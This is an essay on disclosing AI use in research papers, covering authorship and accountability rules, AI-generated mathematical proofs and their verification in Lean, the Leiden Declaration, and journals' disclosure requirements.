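# Disclosing AI Use in Research Papers: Authorship, Acknowledgments, Responsibility and the Judging of Science

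## What authors, acknowledgments and referees do, and where language models enter

Disclosing AI use means stating in a research paper whether and how its authors used artificial intelligence to make it. The AI is nearly always a language model ("model" for short), a system that produces text, code or mathematical arguments in response to written instructions. Researchers use models to correct their English, write up results, find proofs and occasionally do all of the work. Journals, conferences and learned societies have begun to make rules about disclosure. Under the European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025), authors who used such tools to create content should add a declaration describing the tool and its use. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, requires a section on AI use in every submission from 2027 (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues,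 *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, 2026).

The argument over disclosing AI use is sharpest in mathematics, where in 2026 models proved theorems that people had failed to prove for generations. Most proposals would put AI in an existing part of the paper, such as the author list or the acknowledgments, so the argument is hard to follow without knowing what those parts are for.

### The author line

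A paper's author list gives credit, which universities and funders use to award jobs, promotions and grants. It also makes the people listed accountable for the paper. They must answer questions about it, correct it, and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

Many journals, well beyond medicine, take their rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to meet four conditions. Authors must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, drafted the text or reviewed it critically, and approved the final version. They must also agree to answer for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity. Raising money or proofreading does not make someone an author.

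Gift and ghost authorship are old abuses that separate credit from accountability. In gift authorship, someone who did little or nothing, typically a senior colleague, is listed as an author and gets credit for work they could not defend. In ghost authorship, the list omits someone who did a substantial share of the work, such as a writer paid by a drug company, so readers don't know to question them. Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026), a group of journal editors and scholars, conclude in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* that credit and accountability are inseparable. A model that wrote half a paper without disclosure resembles a ghost author, but revealing its role gives readers nobody to hold accountable, which is why journals with a policy on AI authorship refuse to list AI tools as authors.

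In practice, the link between authorship and accountability is looser. Kiermer and colleagues concede that nobody in a large team can realistically vouch for everything, so they ask each author to answer for their own part and at least one to answer for the whole. Of 145 research-intensive American universities with authorship guidelines online in September 2024, only 61 connected credit with accountability in those guidelines.

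Authorship is simpler in mathematics in one way, because teams are usually small. The European Mathematical Society expects every co-author to have contributed significantly and to accept joint responsibility for the paper. But mathematicians usually list themselves in alphabetical order, so the order of names doesn't hint at who did what, as it does in biology.

### Acknowledgments, methods, preprints and referees

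An acknowledgment thanks or names people who helped with a paper but are not authors, such as a colleague who spotted a mistake or someone who edited the English. It gives them a little credit but does not make them accountable for the paper. Readers may take a famous name there as an endorsement, so ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone the authors thank. ICMJE also puts AI help with writing in the acknowledgments, as it does human help with writing.

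A methods section describes how the researchers got their result, in enough detail for others to judge the procedure and ideally repeat it. Readers of a clinical trial cannot examine the patients themselves, so they rely on the paper's account of how many patients there were, who received which drug, and the statistical analysis. When a model has analysed the data or drawn the figures, ICMJE wants its use described in the methods, because that work is part of the evidence.

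A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before a journal has reviewed it, or without a journal. Mathematicians and physicists mostly use the arXiv server, which opened in 1991. Posting a paper there lets others start reading it and establishes who had a result first, but not whether the result is right.

A referee (or reviewer) is an expert who judges a submitted paper for a journal or conference, usually without pay. The European Mathematical Society asks referees to check correctness, significance, novelty and clarity, but leaves final responsibility with the authors. That caution is justified, because refereeing can miss errors. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) includes a history of refereeing by Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes as an outsider but draws on interviews with editors of leading mathematics journals. The editors said that referees first give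 quick opinions on whether a result is important. Checking the proof comes later, takes a long time, and doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct. Refereeing can also work very well, though few papers are read as closely as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993 the referee Nick Katz's questions revealed a gap in that proof, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later.

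Most papers instead get something closer to what Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, call a smell test. Experienced mathematicians form an impression of whether an argument is sound well before they have checked its steps, partly from whether it explains why the result holds and where the difficulty lay. Referees rely on that impression more and more, as papers in some fields run past a hundred pages. It has served them reasonably well because people who lacked the intuition to find a correct proof tended to write in ways that aroused suspicion. But Klowden and Tao point out that a language model's argument can look flawless and still be badly wrong.

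### Why mathematics papers have no methods section

Mathematicians never had to report their methods, because everyone's were the same. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, describes these methods roughly as reading the literature, going for a walk, talking at a whiteboard and eventually writing up the result. A deeper reason for not reporting them is that a proof contains its own evidence. Anyone with the training can check it step by step, and if each step follows, the theorem holds, however the idea came about.

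In principle, a reader of a proof can demand more detail until every step is a plain application of the axioms and rules of logic. Klowden and Tao give the case of Edward Nelson, who announced in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the standard rules of arithmetic, contradict each other. Hardly any mathematicians believed it, but they didn't have to argue for long about whether it was plausible, because critics could point to one subtle flaw. Nelson accepted the criticism and withdrew his claim, whereas disputes over laboratory results are seldom settled so clearly.

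A formal proof applies the principle literally, because it is written so that a program such as Lean can check every step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes the procedure. The user states the theorem in Lean's precise language, then types commands that build the argument piece by piece. For example, to prove that if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c* then *a* ≤ *c* + 1, the user first proves *a* ≤ *c* and then derives the result from it. Lean turns the commands into a single object called the proof term, and a small trusted component called the kernel checks that term against a fixed set of logical rules. If any step is wrong, Lean rejects the proof.

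*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) is a project of nearly two million lines on which people and AI tools worked together. Lean's kernel applied the same rules to every term, whether a person or an AI tool had written it. As Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, correctness then no longer rests on the author's reputation or diligence.

However, *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel checks proofs but not statements. If someone means to prove a claim about all whole numbers but accidentally writes it only for even ones, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. So people still have to check that the statement, and the definitions it depends on, match the paper's prose.

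On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The release consisted of a four-page note and, by Fukui's account, some seventeen million lines of Lean, without a paper. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document. Within about a day volunteers had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and two organisations that look after Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, had certified both proof and statement. The statement was already in Mathlib, so nobody had to wonder whether the prover had chosen an easier one. No referee took part, and no human-readable account of the whole argument yet existed.

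*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a report on AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, takes a view natural to mathematicians: once a theorem has been stated, proved and responsibly verified, its main mathematical value should not depend on whether it was found with pencil and paper or an AI system. Huiberts disagrees about what a paper owes its readers. She argues that papers should describe their methods now that these differ, and that a line crediting a model with Lemma 1 only assigns credit. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit made a similar demand in September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) grants that mathematics can do without reproducibility because its proofs can be checked, but he still wants the details so that others can learn to use the tools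 and work out who had which idea first.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how it was produced. But checking a proof doesn't show whether the key idea was already in someone else's paper, how much of the work the author did, or how often the model failed before it succeeded. Readers used to infer such things from what they knew of how mathematicians work, but they can't when a model was involved.

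### Four levels of involvement

"We used AI" covers so many kinds of use that it conveys almost nothing. In a paper where two mathematicians prove how many colours a certain kind of map needs, for example, a model might have been used at any of four levels.

1. Editing language: the two write the paper themselves and have a model correct the grammar of their introduction.
2. Drafting text from the authors' own results: they work out the whole proof on a blackboard, give a model their notes, and the model writes the paper.
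3. Supplying results that the authors check: they get stuck on a lemma, a smaller statement that the theorem needs, so a model proves it and they go through its proof line by line.
4. Producing both results and text: one of them types in the open problem, and the model returns the theorem, the proof and a finished manuscript.

In other fields, the third-level contribution might be code or a statistical analysis. A paper can also involve more than one level, since authors who took a lemma from a model may well use that model to draft the text too.

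Real statements fit the scheme only roughly. Leysen and colleagues read the AI-use statements of 160 ICLR submissions and sorted 159 of them by the AI's largest contribution. In 61 it had helped with the text or with chores such as formatting and literature search, in 37 with code, and in another 37 with ideas, analysis or proofs. In the remaining 24 it had done research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own. This last group falls between the third and fourth levels, because authors usually add that they reviewed what the AI did. No statement reported a paper that was entirely the work of AI. The statements are authors' own descriptions, and some are vague. "Assist with writing this paper" might mean fixing commas or something much larger. The researchers put vague statements at the lowest level they could mean, so their counts probably understate how much the AI did.

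Whether a disclosure counts as editing or drafting often depends on the verb. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) classifies "polished" and "proofread" as editing, and "wrote" and "drafted" as drafting. This is workable, but the result depends as much on how authors describe their use of the model as on how they used it.

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) makes a distinction that cuts across all four levels, between routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, and delegation in which a model's output determines what the paper claims or how it supports the claim. The same task can fall on either side. Using a model to collect references is routine if the authors then judge each one themselves, but not if they let the model's list determine which earlier work counts. Mirończuk's test is whether the author can still understand,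 justify and defend each claim. The two mathematicians who went through the lemma line by line could defend it at a seminar, but the one who typed in the problem and sent off the result probably could not.

A model-drafted paper is one whose text a model wrote, whoever did the research. A model-generated paper is one whose results and text both came from a model, with people only setting the task or selecting the output. The blackboard paper at the second level is only model-drafted, so a reader who recognised a model's prose in it would be wrong to conclude that a model had done the mathematics. A paper at the fourth level is both. In a mixed case, OpenAI published a set of AI-generated proofs in 2026. According to the company's account in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), its internal model produced the arguments, and people prepared the manuscripts with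 a model's help, doing much of the writing themselves.

The debate comes down to three questions. The first is whom a paper should name, and in what role, when a model has done part of the work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit and responsibility for humans but leaves open how much a human must have done to earn the credit. The second is who answers for a false lemma or a missing citation if the person who signed the paper was in no position to notice it. The third is what a reader can now conclude from clear, orderly prose, which used to be modest evidence that somebody had understood the work. Human authors tend to leave traces where the work was hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and Tao worries that a model's polish removes them.

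## Whether an AI system can be an author

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 a handful of papers and preprints named it as a co-author, including a preprint about its performance on the American medical licensing exam and an editorial in a nursing education journal. Within weeks, the *Science* journals and Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, announced that a language model could not be an author, and the nursing journal printed a correction that removed ChatGPT as an author of the editorial. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, adopted the same position in 2023, and most publishers now follow it.

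### The current rules

COPE holds that AI tools cannot be authors, mainly because they cannot take responsibility for submitted work. It adds that they are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) reasons similarly. Two of its four conditions for authorship are approving the final version and agreeing to be accountable for all of it. Since 2023 the committee has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI into a separate section but still does not allow models to be authors.

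The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest learned society in computing, has the most explicit criteria for authorship. The Columbia mathematician Michael Harris reproduces them in *Quick clarification on authorship*, in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner. Every author must be an identifiable human being. ACM accepts pen names if it has accurate contact details, but it does not accept anonymous authorship or, currently, let a group sign collectively. Each author must also have made a substantial intellectual contribution to some part of the work and must take full responsibility for all of it. People who contributed less belong in the acknowledgments, with a description of what they did.

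ACM excludes models by definition, since it admits only human beings. COPE and ICMJE give reasons, and those reasons amount to a short argument:

1. An author must be accountable for the paper.
2. Accountability takes someone who can answer questions about the paper, correct it, and bear a penalty if it is wrong.
3. A language model cannot do this.
4. So a language model cannot be an author.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them needs some repair.

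### Authors who cannot answer for the paper

In *AI Authorship*, the philosopher Levy (2024) argues that human authors often fail to meet the standard for authorship too. In a large scientific collaboration, a few lead authors can defend the conclusions, while others know only their own part of the work and may barely understand the hypothesis. The leads themselves rely on analyses they lack the expertise to check. Levy points out that models already do things that would earn a person co-authorship in some fields, such as raising objections to a draft argument and rebutting them. He thinks papers should still have some human authors for now, but finds it arbitrary to exclude a machine for lacking an ability that many human authors also lack.

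Levy is right about large collaborations, which is why some journal editors ask each author to answer only for their own part, provided that someone answers for the whole. People can meet this weaker requirement, but models cannot. A statistician who doesn't follow the biology can explain the statistics, and her university can investigate her if the numbers turn out to be invented. So Levy's argument counts against ACM's demand that every author take responsibility for everything, but not against the idea that each author must take responsibility for something. One reader of Levy's post drew the opposite conclusion, replying that if co-authors are neglecting their responsibility, excusing machines as well would weaken the authors' duty to check what the machines produce.

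ACM allows a paper to list an author who met its authorship criteria but died or became incapacitated before publication, if the estate or next of kin gives permission. A dead author cannot answer questions, correct mistakes or be banned, so ACM cannot be requiring every author to be able to do these things after publication. At most, it requires each author to have taken responsibility while able to.

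Credit and accountability for a proof can belong to different people. When Évariste Galois died in 1832, he left a theory of which equations can be solved by formulas. Joseph Liouville published it in 1846, after filling some small gaps and satisfying himself that the method was correct. Liouville vouched for the mathematics and Galois got the credit, and few would say this misrepresented anything. Unlike a language model, though, Galois had made the claims himself, submitted them to the French Academy of Sciences and wanted other mathematicians to judge them.

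The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Every author must have taken responsibility for at least part of the paper, and someone must be available to answer for all of it.

### Answering, correcting and being punished

A current model can do some of what accountability involves. It can explain a step in a proof, often better than the person who typed in the problem, and it can try to fill a gap that a reader finds. But it has no obligation to do either, and no particular copy of a model stays with a paper. The company may withdraw the version that produced the proof, a later version may explain the proof differently, and either will respond only if someone asks.

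A journal has no way to penalise a model. ACM can ban people from publishing, and under its rules a banned person who did enough work to be an author may appear only in the acknowledgments. A ban on a model would affect the people who use it or sell it, but not the model itself. A reader of Harris's newsletter argued that accountability means something only if it can make a difference to whoever is accountable. Harris gives an example in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* After gas leaked from a Union Carbide tank near Bhopal, courts spent decades deciding who was responsible for the deaths, and nobody suggested that the tank was.

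More capable models don't obviously change this. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026), a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, concludes that even systems that can carry out research independently do not qualify as authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. It also rejects calling them "scientists". This reasoning doesn't depend on the quality of the research, so it applies equally to good and poor systems.

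The legal reasons that COPE gives are less secure. Governments can grant legal status, and they have already granted it to companies, which own copyrights and sign contracts. An ethics consultancy complained that COPE, despite being an ethics committee, justifies its position mostly on legal grounds, which change. If a government made AI systems legal persons, COPE would need a new explanation for part of its rule. The point about penalties would still hold unless the new status gave a model something to lose.

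In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers imagines a future in which AI systems read the literature, solve problems they find there and formalise their own solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts the results. He thinks there would then be nothing for a human to take responsibility for. His argument is persuasive about correctness, but authors also answer for whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and for whether they have credited earlier work, which a proof checker such as Lean cannot verify. In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reported that critics accused OpenAI of research misconduct within days of its releasing ten AI-generated results with Lean proofs in August 2026, partly because it had not cited earlier work.

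### Papers signed by a company

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements with more such pairs than he had conjectured. The technical paper listed "OpenAI" as its only author.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses this and several other cases in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. His co-blogger had named the OpenAI researchers who prompted the model and checked its proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had made the result possible and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Fortnow agrees with Bubeck about this paper and compares it to the one in which ATLAS, a large experiment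 at CERN, reported the Higgs boson. That paper has "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and lists its nearly three thousand authors at the end.

The comparison is limited because OpenAI's paper had no list of names at the end. A physicist with a question about ATLAS can find the people who signed, but readers of a paper signed only "OpenAI" have no named person to ask. ACM's bans on anonymous and collective authorship prevent this. Fortnow recognizes the problem and says that if OpenAI published the paper, it should list everyone who worked on the model, with at least one corresponding author to handle the legal matters COPE raises.

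A company is better suited to authorship than a model in some ways. It can sign a copyright agreement, declare its own financial interest in the result and face consequences when a claim turns out to be false. It will probably outlast the employees who prompted the model. But a company can understand a proof only through the people who work there, so a reader with a mathematical question still needs the name of a person to ask.

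Most of the engineers on Fortnow's long list would not have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, as ICMJE requires. Particle physicists have faced this problem for decades. Harris draws on the historian Peter Galison, who traced how their collaborations decided who counted as an author. In 1988, years before it had any measurements, one collaboration at Stanford ruled through its council that all its physicists would be authors of every physics paper and that its engineers would also be authors of the first. In 1994 an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. These rules based authorship on membership and hours more than on contribution to a particular paper. However, everyone they admitted was a person who could object, withdraw or explain their share of the work.

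Soon after the announcement, the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin improved on the model's result in a paper of his own. Researchers often merge a paper presenting a new result with one that quickly improves on it. Fortnow did not expect that here, and could think of no byline for a merged paper except "Sawin and OpenAI". That byline would list the person who had thought about the problem alongside the company that owned the computers. A reader of the post added that Anthropic had since announced its own disproof, with Claude as an author.

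### Credit without accountability

The unit-distance paper left open how to credit a proof that no employee had found. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* addressed this in August. An internal version of its next model, Astra, had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems, using about $2,000 of computation at the company's list prices. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. But it argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both what the system had done and what real human intellectual work is.

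That argument has more support in the existing rules than its critics acknowledge. An employee who typed in one of the problems and then signed the proof would come close to being a gift author, which every journal forbids. Harris replies that OpenAI's position contradicts ACM's criteria, and that the company will have to name human authors if it wants to publish in an ACM journal. He is right that ACM will not accept a model as an author. But ACM also requires a substantial intellectual contribution from each author, so if nobody at OpenAI made one, the paper has no eligible author. It could then not honestly appear in an ACM journal unless people added something substantial to it.

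OpenAI's undertaking is also narrower than an author's, because it covers correctness, whereas ICMJE expects authors to answer for every aspect of the work, including its treatment of earlier research. The company also gives up little under this arrangement. One of the mathematicians who wrote the Leiden Declaration told Harris that OpenAI was cleverly taking "all responsibility and no credit", but "no credit" is too generous, since credit to Astra is advertising for the company that sells it. Harris suspects that OpenAI hopes one of its models will someday win a Fields Medal, though that is a guess about motives and doesn't affect whether the company is right about attribution.

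Machine authorship in mathematics is much older than this dispute. From the late 1980s, Doron Zeilberger listed his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "3B1", the model number of a computer he had used. In 1990 the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory* printed a very short proof of a classical identity with Ekhad as its only author. Zeilberger seriously believed that computers deserve credit for what they contribute, but Ekhad worked much like a pen name, and most readers presumably knew to contact him about a mistake. He had also written many of the programs himself, so crediting Ekhad also credited him in a way that crediting a commercial model does not credit its user.

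Some mathematicians now want to do openly what Zeilberger did half in jest. One of Harris's readers suggested that ACM should let authors list an AI system as a co-author without responsibility. An AI could never be the sole author, but ACM's criteria already require the human authors to answer for all of the content, so he thinks nothing would be lost by naming the system next to them.

Max Lieblich of the University of Washington reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *On disclosure and shame* (October 2026). Torres (2026) summarises the argument in No. 031 of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*. Lieblich thinks treating AI use as something to disclose builds shame into the norm, and he proposes treating an AI's contribution like a person's. Authors would list the AI as a co-author if its contribution was substantive and thank it in the acknowledgments if it only assisted.

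Listing an AI system as an author would treat equal work equally. If a colleague who proved the key lemma would be a co-author, readers can reasonably expect a model that proved it to get the same prominence. But readers can currently assume that everyone on the author line agreed to be there. A human collaborator can argue for a place on the paper, refuse one, or insist on changes before approving the final version. A model's place would depend entirely on its users, some of whom would add it for novelty while others left it off to look better. Listing "Claude" as an author also gives readers little information about what the model did. A sentence stating that Claude found the proof of Lemma 3 is more informative, and it can go anywhere in the paper.

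### The Leiden Declaration and the humanity of authorship

The most widely supported statement against AI authorship is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which appeared on 2 June 2026. It came out of a September 2025 conference on mechanisation and mathematical research at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, attended by about sixty mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists from ten countries. Over the next eight months, a working group of sixteen wrote the declaration. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology convened the group, and Harris was a member. The International Mathematical Union, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University have endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed. At the end of July, Harris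 found no signatories who gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as their affiliation.

Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", the working group wrote that credit and responsibility belong to humans in the mathematical community and should not go to automated systems. It added that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Elsewhere it made human authors solely responsible for correct arguments and accurate, complete citations.

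The signatures are limited evidence of agreement with this clause, because people signed a long document that also covers research funding, copyright and military uses of mathematics. Harris thinks it more realistic that most endorsers agree with most of the document than with all of it. The Carnegie Mellon institute called it an important first step, and the Mathlib Initiative called it a starting point for discussion.

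The clause is also unclear about who gets the credit. One of the values the working group wants to preserve is the attribution of results to specific authors, who take credit for discovering them and responsibility for their correctness. The clause on authorship, however, refers to collective labour. The two are compatible for an ordinary theorem, since a specific author builds on the work of many others. The unit-distance result drew on plenty of collective labour, including the mathematics in the model's training data, but no specific mathematician had solved the problem. Fortnow would not make the people who produced the training data authors even if someone could list them, because mathematicians cite the work they rely on and do not add its creators to the paper.

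Gowers took part in the Leiden conference and agrees with almost all of the eleven recommendations to individual mathematicians, but this clause is one reason he has not signed. He points to the unit-distance problem, which a model solved using difficult mathematics that people had created. People explained the model's proof very well, but nobody credited the solution itself to a human, and Gowers thinks nobody should. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, told Harris that he objects to the same passage for the same reason.

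Harris reads Hales and Gowers as saying that AI systems should be eligible as authors. That may be true of Hales, but Gowers writes that some theorems may have no author. He compares them to stars, most of which have no name, and suspects that mathematicians would get used to such theorems. On this view, OpenAI's refusal to name a human author and the Leiden group's refusal to name a machine could both be right, but mathematicians would have to give up the assumption that every theorem has an author.

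Harris does not think reasoning alone can settle the question. He agrees with the Leiden clause but describes it as a political choice that expresses what mathematicians value, and he notes that the idea of an author has a history and could have developed differently. Sentient Syllabus' *Silicone Coauthors* likewise calls co-authorship a cultural convention that is neither true nor false. Harris would reserve authorship for an entity that intends to be an author. He remarks that if a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. When a reader called the requirement of human authorship obsolete, Harris replied on Silicon Reckoner that he had not paid his fare to the train that took him to Philadelphia, although the train did most of the work. He suggests that mathematicians who disagree should lobby journals' editorial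 boards.

Another reader objected that whether a robot can fall is not a political question, even though nobody used the word "fall" of robots before there were robots. Likewise, the reader argued, if an AI system proves a theorem on its own and writes an original paper, it would be illogical to deny that it is the author. The reader also accused Harris of inconsistency for first calling AI authorship a political question and then giving reasons about intention. Harris replied that he was using rhetoric to persuade, as people do in politics.

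The robot example holds for one sense of "author" but not the other. If an author is just whoever produced the text, a model can be an author as surely as a robot can fall, and a paper that hides this is misleading. But a journal's author line also records who has taken on certain duties. A robot cannot witness a will, whatever its abilities, because the law decides who may be a witness, and journals likewise decide who may sign a paper. Harris is therefore right that this is a choice, but some choices serve readers better than others. Reserving the line for people who can answer for the paper clearly serves readers, as long as the paper also says plainly what the model did.

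### When a single prompt is enough

A rule against listing models as authors doesn't settle which people should be listed. Fortnow considers a researcher outside OpenAI who uses a released model to answer an open question, perhaps with a single prompt. He thinks the researcher should disclose the model's role but need not list OpenAI as an author, because a model becomes a tool once the company has released it.

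Most journals would treat the case this way, but this treatment is hard to reconcile with his verdict on the unit-distance paper. The same model might produce the same proof from the same prompt a week before its release and a week after. Before release, Fortnow would list everyone who built the model as an author. Afterwards, he would list only the person who typed the prompt. Nobody's contribution to the proof changed in between, only who could use the model. Fortnow's rule is practical, since the outside researcher is the only person who has chosen to publish and can answer letters about the paper. But it gives that researcher the credit for a discovery along with the duty to defend it.

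Human author lists are sometimes just as inaccurate. Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026) includes a case in which two professors prove a theorem, have their graduate student write it up, and leave their own names off to help the student's career. Most people would find this kind, but the author line then credits the discovery to someone who didn't make it. By ICMJE's standards, the professors are ghost authors. The case weakens any argument that an author line must record exactly who had the ideas, but it isn't a reason to make author lines less accurate.

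In another of Fortnow's cases, you and a student put equal effort into writing a paper by email, and then you discover that the student has mostly been pasting your messages into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would take the student off the paper, but says it would feel strange to publish it alone.

The answer is fairly clear under the criteria. The student contributed little and probably couldn't defend the half that supposedly came from them. The model contributed a great deal but cannot be accountable. You did half of the work, and if you now check the rest carefully enough to answer for it, you can sign the paper. This seems strange because a single name usually implies that one person had all the ideas. On this paper it would mean only that one person answers for it, so the paper would need to explain where the other half came from. Without that explanation, you would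 be claiming credit you know isn't yours, much as the student did.

Fortnow's last case involves no collaborator. If someone builds an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes its own, Fortnow names the builder as the author. He leaves open who the author is if someone merely tells an ordinary AI agent to read papers, prove theorems and write up the results.

Someone who builds an AI mathematician has made something, but has not proved its theorems, and nobody lists a mathematician's parents or teachers as authors. Someone who only tells an ordinary agent to prove theorems has done even less. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations that drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes the discipline's long-standing norm that authors should understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take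 full responsibility for it. A person who has only instructed an agent may be unable to do any of these things, and so has no better claim to authorship than the agent.

Such a person could still earn authorship by doing the missing work. Gowers imagines that Person A gets a model to solve an important open problem in one attempt, with a formal proof, and that Person B then digests the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. He thinks mathematicians will want to give Person B most of the credit, and that this credit will resemble the gratitude people feel towards the writer of a beautiful textbook. Person B can also meet the accountability requirement, because she understands the proof and can answer questions about it, but she cannot claim to have solved the problem. This has already happened with the unit-distance result, where mathematicians signed a companion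 paper that explained the model's proof and did not claim the solution as their own.

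## What a disclosure statement should say

If the author line lists only people who can answer for a paper, readers have to learn about the model's part elsewhere, usually in the disclosure statement. "We used ChatGPT" alone doesn't show which of the four levels of involvement applies. What else the statement should include depends on why the authors are disclosing.

### Credit, warning and method

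If a model proved Lemma 3 in an otherwise human paper, the authors need only one sentence to give credit, such as "Claude found the proof of Lemma 3." That sentence keeps readers from admiring the authors for an idea they didn't have, and it is equally accurate whether the model succeeded on its first attempt or its fiftieth.

A warning tells readers where a mistake is most likely and how hard anyone has looked for it. "Claude found the proof of Lemma 3, and two of us checked every step" gives Claude the same credit as "Claude found the proof of Lemma 3, and we tested the statement on small cases," but a careful reader would trust the lemma much more after reading the first statement.

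A description of method is for readers who want to know how the result came about, perhaps so that they can do something similar. These readers need to know which version of the model the authors used, what they gave it, how often it failed, and who recognised which attempt was good.

Software citation involves a similar split. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution and reproducibility as separate functions of a citation. For attribution, researchers cite programs whose makers' work mattered to the result, which usually leaves out operating systems, compilers and text editors. For reproducibility, they have to give the exact version, because different versions can produce different results. By the same reasoning, a model that only corrected grammar is close to a text editor, but a model that proved a lemma should be mentioned,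 with a version and date if anyone is to repeat the work.

Real statements serve some of these purposes better than others. *Nothing from Something* (2026), a paper on whether a language model can discover zero, reports that AI use was "restricted to code generation" and lists the GPT, Gemini and Claude families without versions. This works as a rough warning, since any mistakes by a model should be in the code, but it is useless as a description of method. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) mostly uses its statement to deny the model credit. It lists some editing, debugging and citation suggestions, then adds that the model "played no role in formulating the research hypotheses", which protects the authors' own claim to the ideas.

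*Relational Composition as Parallel Transport* (2026) states that its authors used AI to formulate mathematical claims and to "provide ingredients for and assist in the writing of proofs". This credits the AI openly, but it is a weak warning because readers can't tell which proofs the AI helped with. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a paper about a library of formal proofs, gives readers a more useful disclosure. Its authors also used models for theorems and proofs, but they reviewed the results, had Lean verify them "where stated", and recorded in an appendix how far that verification goes. Sceptical readers therefore know which results they still need to check by hand.

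*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) covers all three purposes in a few lines. It gives credit by stating that "AI agents found the constructions and proofs." Its single author warns readers by listing the results that Lean has not checked, and describes the method in an appendix.

### What current rules require

Rules differ on all the main points: which uses authors must disclose, what they must say about them, and where.

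ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* asks authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper, and warns that leaving it out may sometimes count as misconduct. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to the society's journals. An editorial in PLOS Medicine (2026) on 2 December set out recent updates to the policies of PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals. Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* (2026) summarises the publisher's policy as of April. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) draft a shared international standard in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*.

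| Rules | What triggers disclosure | What authors should state | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any use in producing the submitted work | Which tool, and for what purpose | Cover letter, plus acknowledgments (writing help) or methods (data, figures) |
| ACM | Using AI to create content | The use, in full | Acknowledgments, in ACM's example |
| London Mathematical Society | Any use, including language | The tool's name and how it contributed | The relevant point in the paper, or acknowledgments |
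| PLOS, according to Enago | Any contribution to the study or the article | Tools, parts affected, and how authors validated the output | Its own section in the methods, or acknowledgments if there are no methods |
| Draft by Weaver and colleagues | Use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise influences the research or its reporting | The task, chosen from 18 categories | Still open |

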